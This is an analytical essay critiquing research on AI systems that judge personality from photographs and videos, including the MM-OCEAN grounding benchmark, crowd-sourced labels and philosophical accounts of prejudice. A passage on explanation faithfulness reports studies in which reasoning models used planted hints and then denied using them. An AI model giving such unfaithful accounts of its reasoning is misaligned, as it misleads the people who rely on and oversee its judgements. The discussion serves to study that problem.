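They also compared two photographs of 273 people, taken on average eight years apart. A one-point difference in the first photograph's score was associated with a difference of .57 to .69 in the second, depending on the trait. This is good evidence that the scores measure something lasting about a person or how they present themselves, but that lasting thing could be face shape, ethnicity or a preferred hairstyle.

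The draft also reports slopes of .93 to .96 for lines forced through zero, which look even better but mean very little. In the full sample, the scores average about .50 and have a standard deviation of about .12. If the scores from the two photographs were completely unrelated, the expected slope would still be

.50² / (.50² + .12²) ≈ .95

because nearly all of the scores lie close to .50.

### What the photographs predict about pay

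Guenzel and colleagues used a regression to find the combination of the five scores that best predicted pay. They then compared graduates in the top fifth of predicted pay with those in the bottom fifth. The first row of the table adjusts only for graduation year. The second also adjusts for ethnicity, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph, including blur, glasses and facial expression.

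| Difference in first pay after the MBA | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With few controls | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| With all of these controls | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also comparing people in the same occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Guenzel and colleagues point out that the 4.3% for men is larger than the pay gap between White and Black men in the same analysis (3.5%). They also compare it with the 1.4% associated with one standard deviation of attractiveness. That comparison is unfair because the 4.3% is the gap between the top and bottom fifths, which on a bell curve are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. The equivalent gap for attractiveness is nearly as large, at 3.9% (2.8 × 1.4%).

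The scores predict any one person's pay very poorly. The 8.4% gap between the top and bottom fifths implies that men's predicted pay has a standard deviation of about 3%. The standard deviation of their actual pay is roughly 50%, judging from the middle half of the men, who earned between $89,009 and $178,774. The correlation between predicted and actual pay is therefore only about .06, or about .03 with all the controls. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation remains unexplained.

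"Actual pay" is also an estimate. A data company calculated it from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, so the scores predict what sort of job somebody has. We can't tell from them whether a graduate negotiated a better salary than a colleague with the same job.

Predicting pay doesn't show that the software has measured personality. Employers may prefer people who look extraverted, whether or not they are. Graduates from richer families may have better photographs and better contacts. Controlling for attractiveness and blur removes only part of these influences.

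The small correlation also leaves open whether the software is picking up personality. Suppose a photograph's score correlates at .25 with a trait, the trait correlates at .15 with pay, and there is no other connection between the score and pay. The score should then correlate with pay at .25 × .15, or about .04. That is close to the observed figures, so they could reflect personality, but other explanations could produce the same number.

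The five scores may also not measure five separate traits. Men's extraversion scores correlate at .70 with their conscientiousness scores and at .74 with their openness scores, compared with .03 and .35 for women. Questionnaire scores on these traits normally overlap much less than the men's do, and there is no obvious reason why extraversion should go with conscientiousness in men but not in women. Higher conscientiousness scores also predicted faster pay growth for men but slower pay growth for women.

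A direct test would require the graduates' own personality scores, but they took no personality test, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. If they had, a researcher could check whether the photographs still predicted pay among people with the same scores. She could also have strangers rate the photographs to see how much of the link between the photographs and pay comes from first impressions. Guenzel and colleagues don't recommend the method for hiring. They call it "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", because people can't easily change their faces.

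### Automated video interviews

In an automated video interview, applicants record answers to set questions and software rates the recordings. A recording provides much more information than a photograph, including what the applicant says. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion*, built a system that uses the applicants' words and coded facial movements, such as a raised cheek or tightened lips. They used a dataset of 644 people and kept 130 for the final test. The table shows how strongly several systems' ratings correlated with the criterion, which was the average rating from trained observers.

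| Information used | Honesty and humility | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded facial movements | −.04 | .22 | −.03 | .16 |
| Words, with a smaller language model | .33 | .27 | .06 | .00 |
| Video and words, with a general model not trained for the task | .38 | .67 | .56 | .58 |
| Words and facial movements, with Zhang and colleagues' system | .47 | .73 | .52 | .69 |

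The general model ranked people almost as well as the specialised system, but its average squared error was about eight times as large (1.14 compared with .14). As Cronbach's components imply, a judge can rank people nearly correctly and still use the scale badly.

To find out what their system depended on, Zhang and colleagues retrained it with one source of information removed at a time. Without facial movements, its average error rose from .140 to .157. Without words, it rose to .254, no better than the facial-movement system in the first row. For agreeableness, the system did better without facial movements. The test included only 130 people, so the small overall benefit of using facial movements could be due to chance.

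This is weak support for the idea that accurate ratings rest on micro-cues, but it isn't a complete test. The system examined seven consecutive frames around each of about four moments per video, roughly one second of footage in total at thirty frames per second, so it could have missed slower habits, such as how often somebody looks away. When Zhang and colleagues reduced each excerpt to a single frame, the language model that described the face often invented movements that a still picture can't show.

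Words also mattered partly because of how the interview was designed. Psychologists wrote the questions to draw out particular traits, and the trained observers whose ratings served as the standard had seen the same interviews as the software. Agreement with these observers can show that the software interprets answers as they do, even if the applicant behaves quite differently at work.

*Traits Run Deep* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) won the personality track of a 2025 competition that also used interviews with 644 people. Words again predicted the scores better than the face or the voice alone. But the system also gave the language model each applicant's age, gender, education and work experience, so some of its success could come from what observers expect of, say, an older graduate with a long career. Removing those four facts from the instructions and repeating the ratings would be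 a simple intervention test.

Self-reports are harder for a model to predict than interviewers' ratings. In 2022, Louis Hickman and colleagues tested automated ratings on three sets of mock video interviews with 1,073 people in total. They trained some models to predict interviewers' ratings and others to predict participants' own questionnaire answers. The models trained on interviewers' ratings worked moderately well on a different set of interviews and predicted some academic outcomes. There was little evidence that the ratings from models trained on self-reports were either consistent or valid.

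## Asking an AI to point to its evidence

Altering recordings takes time, and most people who receive an AI's rating can't do it. Asking the model what it saw is easier. In May 2026, Kang and colleagues released MM-OCEAN, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that does roughly this. A model rates the person in a clip, explains its ratings and takes a multiple-choice quiz about what the person did. The 51% figure for correct ratings without grounding comes from the quiz, so its meaning depends on who wrote the questions and what counts as passing.

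### How the questions came about

The benchmark has 1,104 clips of about fifteen seconds each. They come from ChaLearn First Impressions, a public collection of YouTube videos in which one person talks to the camera. Kang and colleagues prepared the questions in five stages, with AI models doing most of the writing:

1. A model called the Observer drafted descriptions of single events, such as a pause, and noted when each one happened. Twenty-four trained people checked the drafts against the videos. They accepted 78.2%, corrected 14.6% and deleted 5.9%.
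2. A model called the Psychologist received the checked events and the person's trait scores. It wrote an argument for each score and had to cite at least one event.
3. The Examiner turned the events and arguments into seven questions per clip, each with six possible answers.
4. The Aligner looked for impossible times and for answers that contradicted the Psychologist.
5. Two language models tried to answer the questions without the video. The researchers dropped every question that both got right, and human reviewers checked the rest. This left 5,320 questions, or 4.8 per clip.

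The human checking is a strength, but people who check a draft may accept things they wouldn't have written themselves. The checkers judged 45,609 drafted events and added only 605 that the Observer had missed. When two people checked the same clip, their verdicts agreed 77% of the time. This is only modestly better than chance, since two people who accepted, corrected and deleted drafts at random, each as often as the checkers did overall, would agree about 64% of the time.

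### From quiz answers to a Prejudice Rate

The benchmark scores each clip as a success or failure on three tasks. The rating succeeds if the model picks exactly the right level, out of five, for at least three of the five traits. The explanation succeeds if another AI model, GPT-4o mini, gives it an average of at least 7 out of 10 for how much evidence it covers, how logical it is, whether the cues are real and whether they point in the right direction. The quiz succeeds if the model answers at least half of the clip's questions correctly. Kang and colleagues combine these results into four rates:

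| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Prejudice Rate | Clips with a correct rating and a failed quiz ÷ clips with a correct rating |
| Confabulation Rate | Clips with a correct rating and a failed explanation ÷ clips with a correct rating |
| Integration-failure Rate | Clips with a passed quiz and a wrong rating ÷ clips with a passed quiz |
| Holistic-Grounding Rate | Clips that succeed on all three tasks ÷ all clips |

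Suppose a model rates 60 of 100 clips correctly and passes the quiz on 75, including 45 of those 60. Its Prejudice Rate is 15/60, or 25%, and its Integration-failure Rate is 30/75, or 40%. If its explanations also succeed on 30 of the 45, its Holistic-Grounding Rate is 30/100, or 30%.

The Prejudice Rate and the Confabulation Rate don't measure quite what their names suggest. Earlier in the paper, Kang and colleagues call a rating that cites no cues a prejudice, but the Prejudice Rate ignores what the model cited. A model could mention three real glances in its explanation and still count as prejudiced because it failed a quiz about other moments. The Confabulation Rate counts every weak explanation of a correct rating, even if the model invented nothing.

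The pass mark also depends on how many questions remained after filtering. A model needs two correct answers on a clip with four questions, but three on a clip with five. If it has an even chance of answering each question correctly, it will pass 69% of the four-question clips and only 50% of the five-question clips.

### Two models and a lowered gaze

Kang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a clip of a young man talking about his video-editing software. His label for extraversion was low, and both GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated him low. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a "calm and measured tone" and little outward energy. Gemini 3 Flash's mentioned a low-energy voice and frequent looking away. The judge gave the explanations 7.8 and 8.2, respectively.

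In one quiz question, the models had to pick the trait that the man's behaviour between 4.9 and 8.7 seconds most directly supported. According to the checked description, he looks down and to the left while he keeps talking with a neutral face. In the answer key, this counts as inward thinking and therefore as a sign of low extraversion. Gemini 3 Flash gave that answer. GPT-4o chose high conscientiousness, on the grounds that the man was thinking carefully.

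Kang and colleagues conclude that only Gemini 3 Flash could locate the behaviour that supports the rating. But the question already gave the time, so neither model had to locate anything. GPT-4o's answer also suggests that it took the man to be thinking, as the key did, and disagreed about which trait thinking shows. I would not be confident that the key is right, given Glenberg's finding that people look away more when questions are hard. The man may simply have been choosing his words. (The two models differed in the same way on the clip's other six questions, so the contrast between them doesn't depend on this one.)

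The explanations may also include invented evidence. Kang and colleagues describe sampling still frames from each video for the models. Both models described a voice, but if they received no sound, those descriptions had no basis in the recording. The judge might not catch such an invention, because it is given the written list of events and not the video.

### What the 27 models scored

The results describe models available in May 2026. These are some of them, with the rates as percentages:

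| Model | Ratings correct | Quiz answers correct | Prejudice Rate | Holistic-Grounding Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1 | 66.5 | 17.2 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3 | 70.6 | 10.8 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 15.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.9 | 36.6 | 64.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 40.7 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.6 | 17.5 | 87.9 | 0.3 |
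| *Average of all 27* | 49.7 | 42.7 | 51.3 | 10.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best Holistic-Grounding Rate, succeeding on all three tasks for only a third of the clips. When Kang and colleagues raised the pass mark for explanations from 7 to 8, the best rate fell to about 4.7%, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

The average Prejudice Rate of 51.3% adds almost no information to the quiz scores, because Prejudice Rate and quiz score correlate at −.99 across the 27 models. A model that does badly on the quiz gets a high Prejudice Rate almost regardless of how well it rates people. Saying that half of the correct ratings are prejudices is therefore close to saying that the models failed the quiz on about half of the clips.

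On average, the models correctly answered 64.8% of questions about the sequence of a person's actions, but only 34.6% of those about when an expression changed and 30.7% of those about what was happening in a small region of the picture. Guessing would give 16.7%. Part of the difficulty may come from the gaps between frames. A model that receives eight evenly spaced frames from a fifteen-second clip gets one about every two seconds, so an expression that lasts one second could fall between them.

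Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on these questions. The nearest recent evidence is *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of questions about still pictures that people find easy to answer. All eight models tested did worst at what the paper calls grounding. GPT-6 Astra had the best grounding score, 31.7%, compared with its 83.4% on telling apart fine visual details. However, about four-fifths of the grounding questions involve counting objects, and Su and colleagues removed questions that the models could already answer reliably. The results suggest that some precise visual tasks remain hard for newer models, but they don't show how well those models would find a glance in a video.

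### A rater who always answers "medium"

Kang and colleagues compare the models' ratings with random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. That standard is too easy, because 47.5% of the labels are "medium". A program that always answered "medium", without watching the video, would have been more accurate than 8 of the 27 models.

It would do even better by the size of its errors. The other labels are 1.8% very low, 17.8% low, 30.4% high and 2.5% very high, so the program's average error would be

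.178 + .304 + 2 × (.018 + .025) ≈ .57 levels

Seventeen models made larger errors than they would have made by rating everybody as average. This is Cronbach's old problem, in which a judge with some insight can be less accurate than one who treats everybody as average.

The 17 models may still have learned something from the clips. Because they had no access to the researchers' cutoffs, a model might rank people well but rate someone "high" whom the benchmark labels "medium". Reporting the correlation between ratings and scores for each trait, as well as the share of exact matches, would help show whether this happened.

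### Labels from a crowd

The labels come from strangers' impressions. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) describes how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched two clips and chose which person showed a trait more strongly. They could also answer that they didn't know. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) reports about 345,000 pairs for 10,000 clips, so each clip appeared in about 69 comparisons on average. A single worker judged each pair.

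The dataset's creators turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It gives clip A a score *a* and clip B a score *b*, and assumes that the chance of a worker choosing A is

*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Kang and colleagues then divided that range into five levels. A low score for extraversion therefore means somebody seemed less extraverted than the other people in the collection, who had all chosen to talk to a camera on YouTube.

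These scores measure apparent personality in a single clip. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) notes that the same person can have different scores in different clips. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) accordingly treats personality in this dataset as a property of the clip rather than the person.

The choices also reflect the workers' views of certain groups. Jacques Junior and colleagues found that when workers compared a woman with a man, they more often judged the woman to be more open. They also saw older men as more conscientious than younger ones. Converting the choices into scores widened the gap between women and men on every trait, probably because combining many choices cancels out personal taste but not shared preferences, as in Kenny's model. An AI that shares the crowd's stereotypes can therefore gain accuracy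 on this benchmark without observing anyone's behavior.

The neuroticism scores used to mark the models may also be reversed. The models rated this trait correctly only 37.7% of the time, compared with 49% to 55% for the other traits, and their average error was .87 levels. Kang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to infer inner feelings from short clips. But *Explaining First Impressions* reports that the dataset's creators had reversed the trait, so that a high score meant emotional stability, and Kang and colleagues don't mention reversing it back. If they didn't, a model that correctly rated a calm man low in neuroticism would be marked wrong. The error would also affect the quiz questions about neuroticism, but it is easy to check for.

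Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their clips each show one person speaking English, mostly in Western settings, and they warn against treating the scores as objective truth across cultures. They also discourage using the benchmark to justify hiring software without consent and fairness checks.

### Evidence written to fit the label

The crowd workers chose between people but didn't list their reasons. The Psychologist was then given each score and supplied reasons for it. For the young man with the editing software, it was given a low extraversion score and had to explain it. If the score had been high, it would have had to argue for that from the same fifteen seconds, perhaps by pointing out that he kept talking.

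The answer key therefore contains one AI model's explanation of a crowd's impression. The explanation may be right, but nobody has shown that the cues in it influenced the crowd, let alone that they are valid signs of the trait. One could test the procedure by giving the Psychologist false labels. If reviewers found its arguments for the false labels just as convincing, we could learn little from the arguments about why the crowd gave the true labels.

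The questions about what would have happened otherwise have a similar weakness. In the clip of the man who leans in with raised eyebrows, the answer marked correct is that his agreeableness would drop from high to medium without the gesture. No one tested this by removing the gesture and asking a new crowd, though someone could, so the answer is the Examiner's guess.

Questions about time and place depend less on the Psychologist, but many have little to do with personality. One question gives the position of a small box around the same man's mouth at 12.6 seconds, and the correct answer is that the mouth is slightly open for emphasis. A viewer could miss this and still have good reasons to think he is agreeable.

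Kang and colleagues concede in an appendix that a high Prejudice Rate may partly reflect which cues they asked about and which wrong answers they offered, rather than a general inability to ground judgements in evidence. This matters because the main text presents the rate as a finding about the models.

The judge of the explanations isn't independent of the labels either. GPT-4o mini marked explanations 2.1 to 3.4 points lower when the rating was wrong. Kang and colleagues had shown it the right answer, so it could mark an explanation down simply for arguing towards the wrong level, though they take the lower marks as a sign that it responds to correctness and not style. Two other AI judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlations of .94 and .92), so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of one judge, but all three worked from the same labels.

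There is no human score to compare with any of this. The paper describes 153 questions that no model answered correctly as "human-only", but doesn't report that people could answer them. Some may just have wrong answers in the key. (The table that lists them covers 8,475 questions rather than 5,320, so it probably includes some that the researchers later removed.)

*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models notice momentary states such as hesitation and scepticism. Five trained people who saw only short video clips scored 38.9 on average, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference. The best general-purpose model scored 40.9 on a larger set of clips. The people who produced the reference had seen the surrounding conversation, so parts of the reference were probably impossible to recover from a clip alone. The same could be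 true of fifteen seconds of a YouTube video.

Ravi and colleagues also made the opposite choice about cues, having their raters make overall judgements with the help of definitions and examples rather than cue checklists. They cite Ambady and Rosenthal for this, including the 1992 meta-analysis that Kang and colleagues cite in favour of small cues.

### Whether finding cues went with rating correctly

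If accurate ratings rest on small cues, models that are better at finding cues should generally be better at rating. Quiz scores and rating accuracy do correlate across the 27 models, at .65. But this doesn't show that finding the cues helped with the ratings, since the weakest models are bad at both tasks and the strongest tend to be good at both, as one would expect of almost any two tests.

Some models, however, did much better than others on the quiz but little or no better at rating people. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick rated people with about equal accuracy (56.0% and 55.9%), although GPT-5.5 scored 30 points higher on the quiz. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, quiz accuracy rose by 34.5 points and rating accuracy by 2.7 points. GPT-5.4, which came between them, did much better than GPT-4o on the quiz but worse on the ratings.

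Kang and colleagues suggest that models' ability to rate personality levels off early, while their ability to retrieve cues keeps improving. The GPT models fit this pattern, but not all the others do. Gemini 3 Flash rated people 21 points more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored only 10 points higher on the quiz. Models from different generations also differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of being better at finding cues.

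It is more informative to look within one model and ask whether it rates a clip better when it passes that clip's quiz. GPT-5.5's Integration-failure Rate was 36.5%, so it rated 63.5% of the well-grounded clips correctly. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for all clips, but we can estimate it. GPT-5.5 got 56% of individual trait ratings right. Suppose that its successes on the five traits are independent of one another and equally likely. With *p* = .56, the chance of getting at least three right is

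10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ .61

On this estimate, passing the quiz was associated with only a slightly better chance of a correct rating: 63.5%, compared with about 61% overall. The assumption probably isn't quite true. If the model tends to get all of a person's traits right or all of them wrong, the overall figure would be lower, perhaps as low as 56%, and the advantage of the well-grounded clips would be larger.

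The comparison also obscures how the model did on the clips where it failed the quiz, because there were few of them. If 61% of all clips had correct ratings, the published rates imply that GPT-5.5 failed the quiz on about 19% of clips and rated about 51% of those correctly, noticeably below the 63.5% for clips where it passed. But the 51% estimate is extremely sensitive to the overall figure. The estimate would be only 39% if the overall figure were 58%, and about 60% if it were 63%. So we can't tell from the published figures whether grounding mattered a lot or hardly at all. Kang and colleagues say they will release the results for every clip, and a two-by-two count for each model would answer the question.

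A link in those data would still need careful interpretation, because the Psychologist chose the evidence to fit the label. A model that thinks a man is low in extraversion can pick the quiz answer that matches this belief, as Gemini 3 Flash may have done. Its correct rating would then help it pass the quiz, not the reverse.

Other tests suggest that an AI can judge people well without relying much on visible cues. In *FriendBench* (2026), a crowd of people and an AI model judged how well two people in a conversation knew each other. With video, the crowd was right about 72% of the time, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from the model's. But seeing the conversation helped the crowd more than it helped the model, which apparently relied mostly on what the two people said.

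Seeing accurately also doesn't prevent prejudice. *Melange* (2026) tested whether seven models judged people in pictures unfairly because they misperceived them. The models identified the relevant person, such as the one who looked wealthier, with accuracies between 90.5% and 93.1%, but their fairness scores ranged from .08 to .90. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the lowest fairness score, yet it was right about the pictures 92.6% of the time. A model like this could correctly answer questions about what a person is doing and still base its judgement on the person's group.

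### Whether the cited cue was the one used

Even a perfect quiz score would not show which cues a model used for its rating. The model may be able to find a glance when asked about it, and may mention it in its explanation, without having used it to make the rating.

People have the same problem. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own judgements. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another, people read about a woman applying for a job and rated her on qualities such as likeability. The experimenters had varied the details in her file, so they could measure what affected the ratings. For most qualities, people's reports of what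 had influenced them didn't match these effects, but did match the guesses of outsiders who had only heard which details might matter.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgement by drawing on common beliefs about what ought to influence it. Such an explanation is correct when the belief happens to be correct.

An AI model that has read millions of human explanations can easily produce a plausible one. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what caused the answer (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). A common way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause. The same paper describes earlier work in which models that write out their reasoning used such hints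 and then denied there were any.

Another method is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. The studies that *Lie to Me* reviews have mixed results. One comparison found that models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, though it used only one kind of hint. Another study found that explanations were often unfaithful even when nobody had planted a hint.

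It can also matter which text one reads. Many models write private reasoning before they answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about cases where one is more faithful than the other. An employer who sees only a short summary beside a candidate's score might miss an influence that the longer reasoning mentioned.

Some researchers think the tests with hints are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation may leave something out and still be accurate about what it includes. Models may also know some things about themselves that outsiders don't. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, summarises studies in which models predicted their own behaviour and explained their own inner workings better than other models could. So an AI's account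 of its rating is worth reading, but it needs checking.

Personality ratings could be checked with an intervention test on the cue that the model cited. Gemini 3 Flash's cue was that the young man often looked away, so a researcher could edit the clip to make him look at the camera throughout and see whether his extraversion rating goes up.

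## Deciding whether a rating is a perception or a prejudice

If editing the clip to make the young man look at the camera raised his extraversion rating, we would know that his gaze had affected the rating, but not whether to call the original rating a perception or a prejudice. Kang and colleagues answer this with a definition, but the best-known accounts of prejudice don't depend on whether a judge cites any cues.

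### Accounts of prejudice

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport briefly defined prejudice as "thinking ill of others without sufficient warrant", where warrant means good enough evidence. On this view, calling a man dishonest because of his passport photograph is a prejudice, even if the judge cites his narrow eyes, because such photographs reveal very little about honesty.

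Allport added that a hasty judgement becomes a prejudice only if the person keeps it when new knowledge contradicts it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker treats this resistance as central to prejudice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). For her, prejudiced people resist counter-evidence because they are emotionally invested in the belief, and they are usually at fault for doing so. An interviewer who thinks a quiet candidate is unsociable, but changes her mind when she hears him chatting with the receptionist, was mistaken but not prejudiced.

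An AI model presumably has no emotional investment in its ratings, so it may be incapable of prejudice in Fricker's full sense. But its ratings can still stay the same despite contrary evidence. If a researcher adds a minute of lively conversation to a clip and the low extraversion rating doesn't change, something other than the person's behaviour is probably keeping it low.

Anna Boncompagni, another philosopher, thinks Fricker's account of prejudice is not completely clear. She compares a prejudice to a "hinge", an assumption that people rely on when they weigh evidence and so rarely question.

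Endre Begby argues in *The Epistemology of Prejudice* that people can be prejudiced without having mishandled their evidence. He defines a prejudice as a negative, false stereotype about a social group. His example, taken from Nomy Arpaly, is Solomon, a boy from an isolated farming village who believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. The people around him say so, and no woman he knows has shown any talent for it. Arpaly and Fricker don't blame him at this stage. They would call him prejudiced if he went to university, met women who excelled at abstract thinking and kept his belief.

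Begby thinks Solomon could keep his belief about women without making any error. A stereotype describes what is typical and so allows exceptions, just as "ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks do. Solomon can also reason that universities select the cleverest women, so he should expect to meet clever women there even if his belief is true. In *Prejudiced Belief*, Begby compares people like Solomon with scientists who had good evidence for theories that turned out to be false.

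An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this defence. Suppose Solomon thinks that women's ability averages one standard deviation below men's, with the same bell-shaped spread, and that the university admits everyone who is more than one standard deviation above the male average. If he were right, the women admitted would average only 0.15 standard deviations below the men, so meeting brilliant women gives him little reason to change his mind. But his belief also implies that there should be about seven male students for every female one. If half the students are women, and both sexes had the same chance to apply, that ratio is strong evidence against his belief, and Begby's defence works only if Solomon hasn't thought to count.

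An employer whose software marks down applicants from some group can end up in Solomon's position. Even if the few she hires from that group all do well, she can attribute this to the software picking the exceptions.

According to a review of his book *Prejudice*, Begby holds that people don't deserve blame for a prejudice based on good evidence, but can still be liable for the harm it causes. The same could be true of a developer who trained a model in good faith on misleading data.

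### Bias in what a judge sees

These accounts mostly concern what people believe. Susanna Siegel argues in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017) that prejudice can also affect what people see. In her example, Jill believes that Jack is angry with her. This belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes that as confirmation. Siegel thinks the experience gives Jill less reason to believe he is angry than it would if her belief hadn't shaped it. Yet Jill could sincerely cite a cue, such as a tight jaw, as evidence of his anger.

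Jessie Munton's *Perceptual Skill and Social Structure* (2019) describes a harder case, in which nobody has made an obvious mistake. People's visual systems fill in a scene using regularities from past experience. If an unjust society has determined which regularities a person encounters, their vision may be biased even though it has learned from them correctly. Munton argues that the fault lies partly in the social structure, so we can't find it by examining only how the person responded to the evidence.

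A similar problem can arise in an AI model, because it has to describe behaviour before citing it as evidence. If it describes the same raised voice as "enthusiastic" in one speaker and "aggressive" in another, its evidence is already biased.

A researcher can test for this by changing the speaker's accent, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how much a behaviour affects the rating. Let *T* be the amount of lively talk in a clip, and let *A* be 1 for one accent and 0 for the other:

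*R* = *a* + *bT* + *cA* + *dTA*

The coefficient *c* is the accent's own effect, and *d* shows whether the effect of lively talk on the rating depends on the accent. If *b* is .6 and *d* is −.4, one more unit of lively talk raises the rating by .6 for one group and by only .2 for the other. The model would be responding to behaviour in both groups and could cite it accurately, but it would still be treating the groups differently by giving the same behaviour less weight in one of them.

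### When the generalisation is true

Some stereotypes are accurate, and Begby's definition of prejudice excludes them. Fricker also accepts that people need reliable stereotypes to decide quickly whom to believe. In her example, a buyer distrusts a used-car salesman who is in fact honest. If most used-car salesmen really are dishonest, she thinks the buyer has had bad luck and isn't prejudiced. Begby replies that few of us have ever checked whether used-car salesmen are dishonest, so our own habits are hardly better than Solomon's.

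Even a true generalisation justifies only a small adjustment if the difference between groups is small. Suppose that people with a certain accent average .2 standard deviations higher in extraversion than people without it. If we always guess that a person with the accent is more extraverted than a person without it, we will be right about 56% of the time. A model that raises their ratings by .8 standard deviations is adjusting by four times the true difference, so most of the adjustment is unjustified.

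Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to judge somebody by a statistic, even if it is true and used correctly. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) discusses an accident that a taxi caused at night. The only evidence of whose taxi it was is that Red Cab runs six in ten of the taxis in town. Red Cab is probably responsible, but most people feel that a court shouldn't make it pay on this evidence alone. Thomson thinks the court needs individualised evidence, which has an appropriate causal connection with the fact in question. A witness who saw a red taxi would provide it, because the taxi's colour helped cause what the witness saw.

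Thomson was writing about courts, but her distinction also helps with personality. Extraversion makes people talk more, so talking a lot is individualised evidence of extraversion, though not conclusive. An accent isn't individualised evidence of extraversion, because extraversion doesn't cause it. A tidy room might be individualised evidence of conscientiousness, because a conscientious person may have tidied it, but a bookshelf that somebody edited into the video is not.

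In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson focuses more on respect for people's choices. For him, treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and not belittling their ability to choose for themselves. This allows the use of group statistics, but an employer who decides from an accent that a candidate is unsociable, and ignores the three years she spent running a debating club, has failed to treat her as an individual. The employer could also fail by relying on a single glance, because a glance reveals little about how somebody has chosen to live.

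Critics doubt that individualised evidence is special. Frederick Schauer points out in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgements based on it rely on generalisations. Inferring that someone is extraverted because they talk a lot, for example, depends on what talkative people are usually like. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information about them, which can include statistics about their group. These objections don't refute Thomson's causal distinction, but her defenders still have to explain why it matters morally when both kinds of evidence are equally accurate.

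Munton raises a more practical objection in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). A statistic can be true of the people it describes and still be a poor guide to others. If people with some accent seem extraverted in a collection of YouTube videos, it doesn't follow that nurses with the same accent will be. An employer can use data on her own applicants to check whether the pattern holds for them.

A rating based only on a group average isn't a perception of the person, even if using the average is fair, because anyone else in the group would have received the same rating.

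### Two cases that the definition gets wrong

A hypothetical nurse is good at sensing which strangers are warm but can't say how she does it. She rates 300 people from one-minute clips, and her ratings correlate at .40 with reports from the people's friends. The correlation is almost as strong among people of the same age, sex and accent. When she sees only a still picture of each person with a neutral expression, her accuracy disappears. She must be responding to something people do, but because she cites no cues, all her ratings are prejudices under Kang and colleagues' definition.

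Philosophers disagree about whether the nurse's ratings are justified, but neither side has to call her prejudiced. Reliabilists think a reliable way of forming beliefs is enough. Internalists think she needs reasons she can reflect on, though they could accept her track record as a reason once she knows about it.

Their usual example of such a skill is sorting day-old chicks by sex, which experts supposedly do without knowing how. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar briefly told novices which shape to look for, and the novices then sorted photographs of chicks about as well as experts did. Other people can therefore identify cues that an expert never mentions.

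Software could give a man a low rating for conscientiousness and cite his regional accent, with the exact second at which he drops a consonant. Anyone could find that cue in the recording. The rating would still be based on a stereotype, but it would not meet the definition of prejudice because it cites a cue.

Kang and colleagues formally require only that each trait judgement cite at least one observation, and they sort observations into expression, action, audio and background. An accent could therefore count as audio and a bookshelf as background, although they might answer that an accent isn't the right kind of behavioural cue.

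The definition could also require the cited cue to be a valid sign of the trait. This would solve the problem with the accent, but the nurse would still count as prejudiced for being unable to put the reasons into words. Nobody could then apply the definition just by reading an explanation, because testing a cue's validity takes data on many people.

### The best defence of the rule

The rule makes more sense as a demand for accountability in high-stakes decisions. An applicant who receives only a score of 2 for sociability can't argue with it. If the employer tells her that she kept looking away, she can reply that the questions were on a second screen. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see why an algorithm made a decision can't challenge it when it is unfair or wrong.

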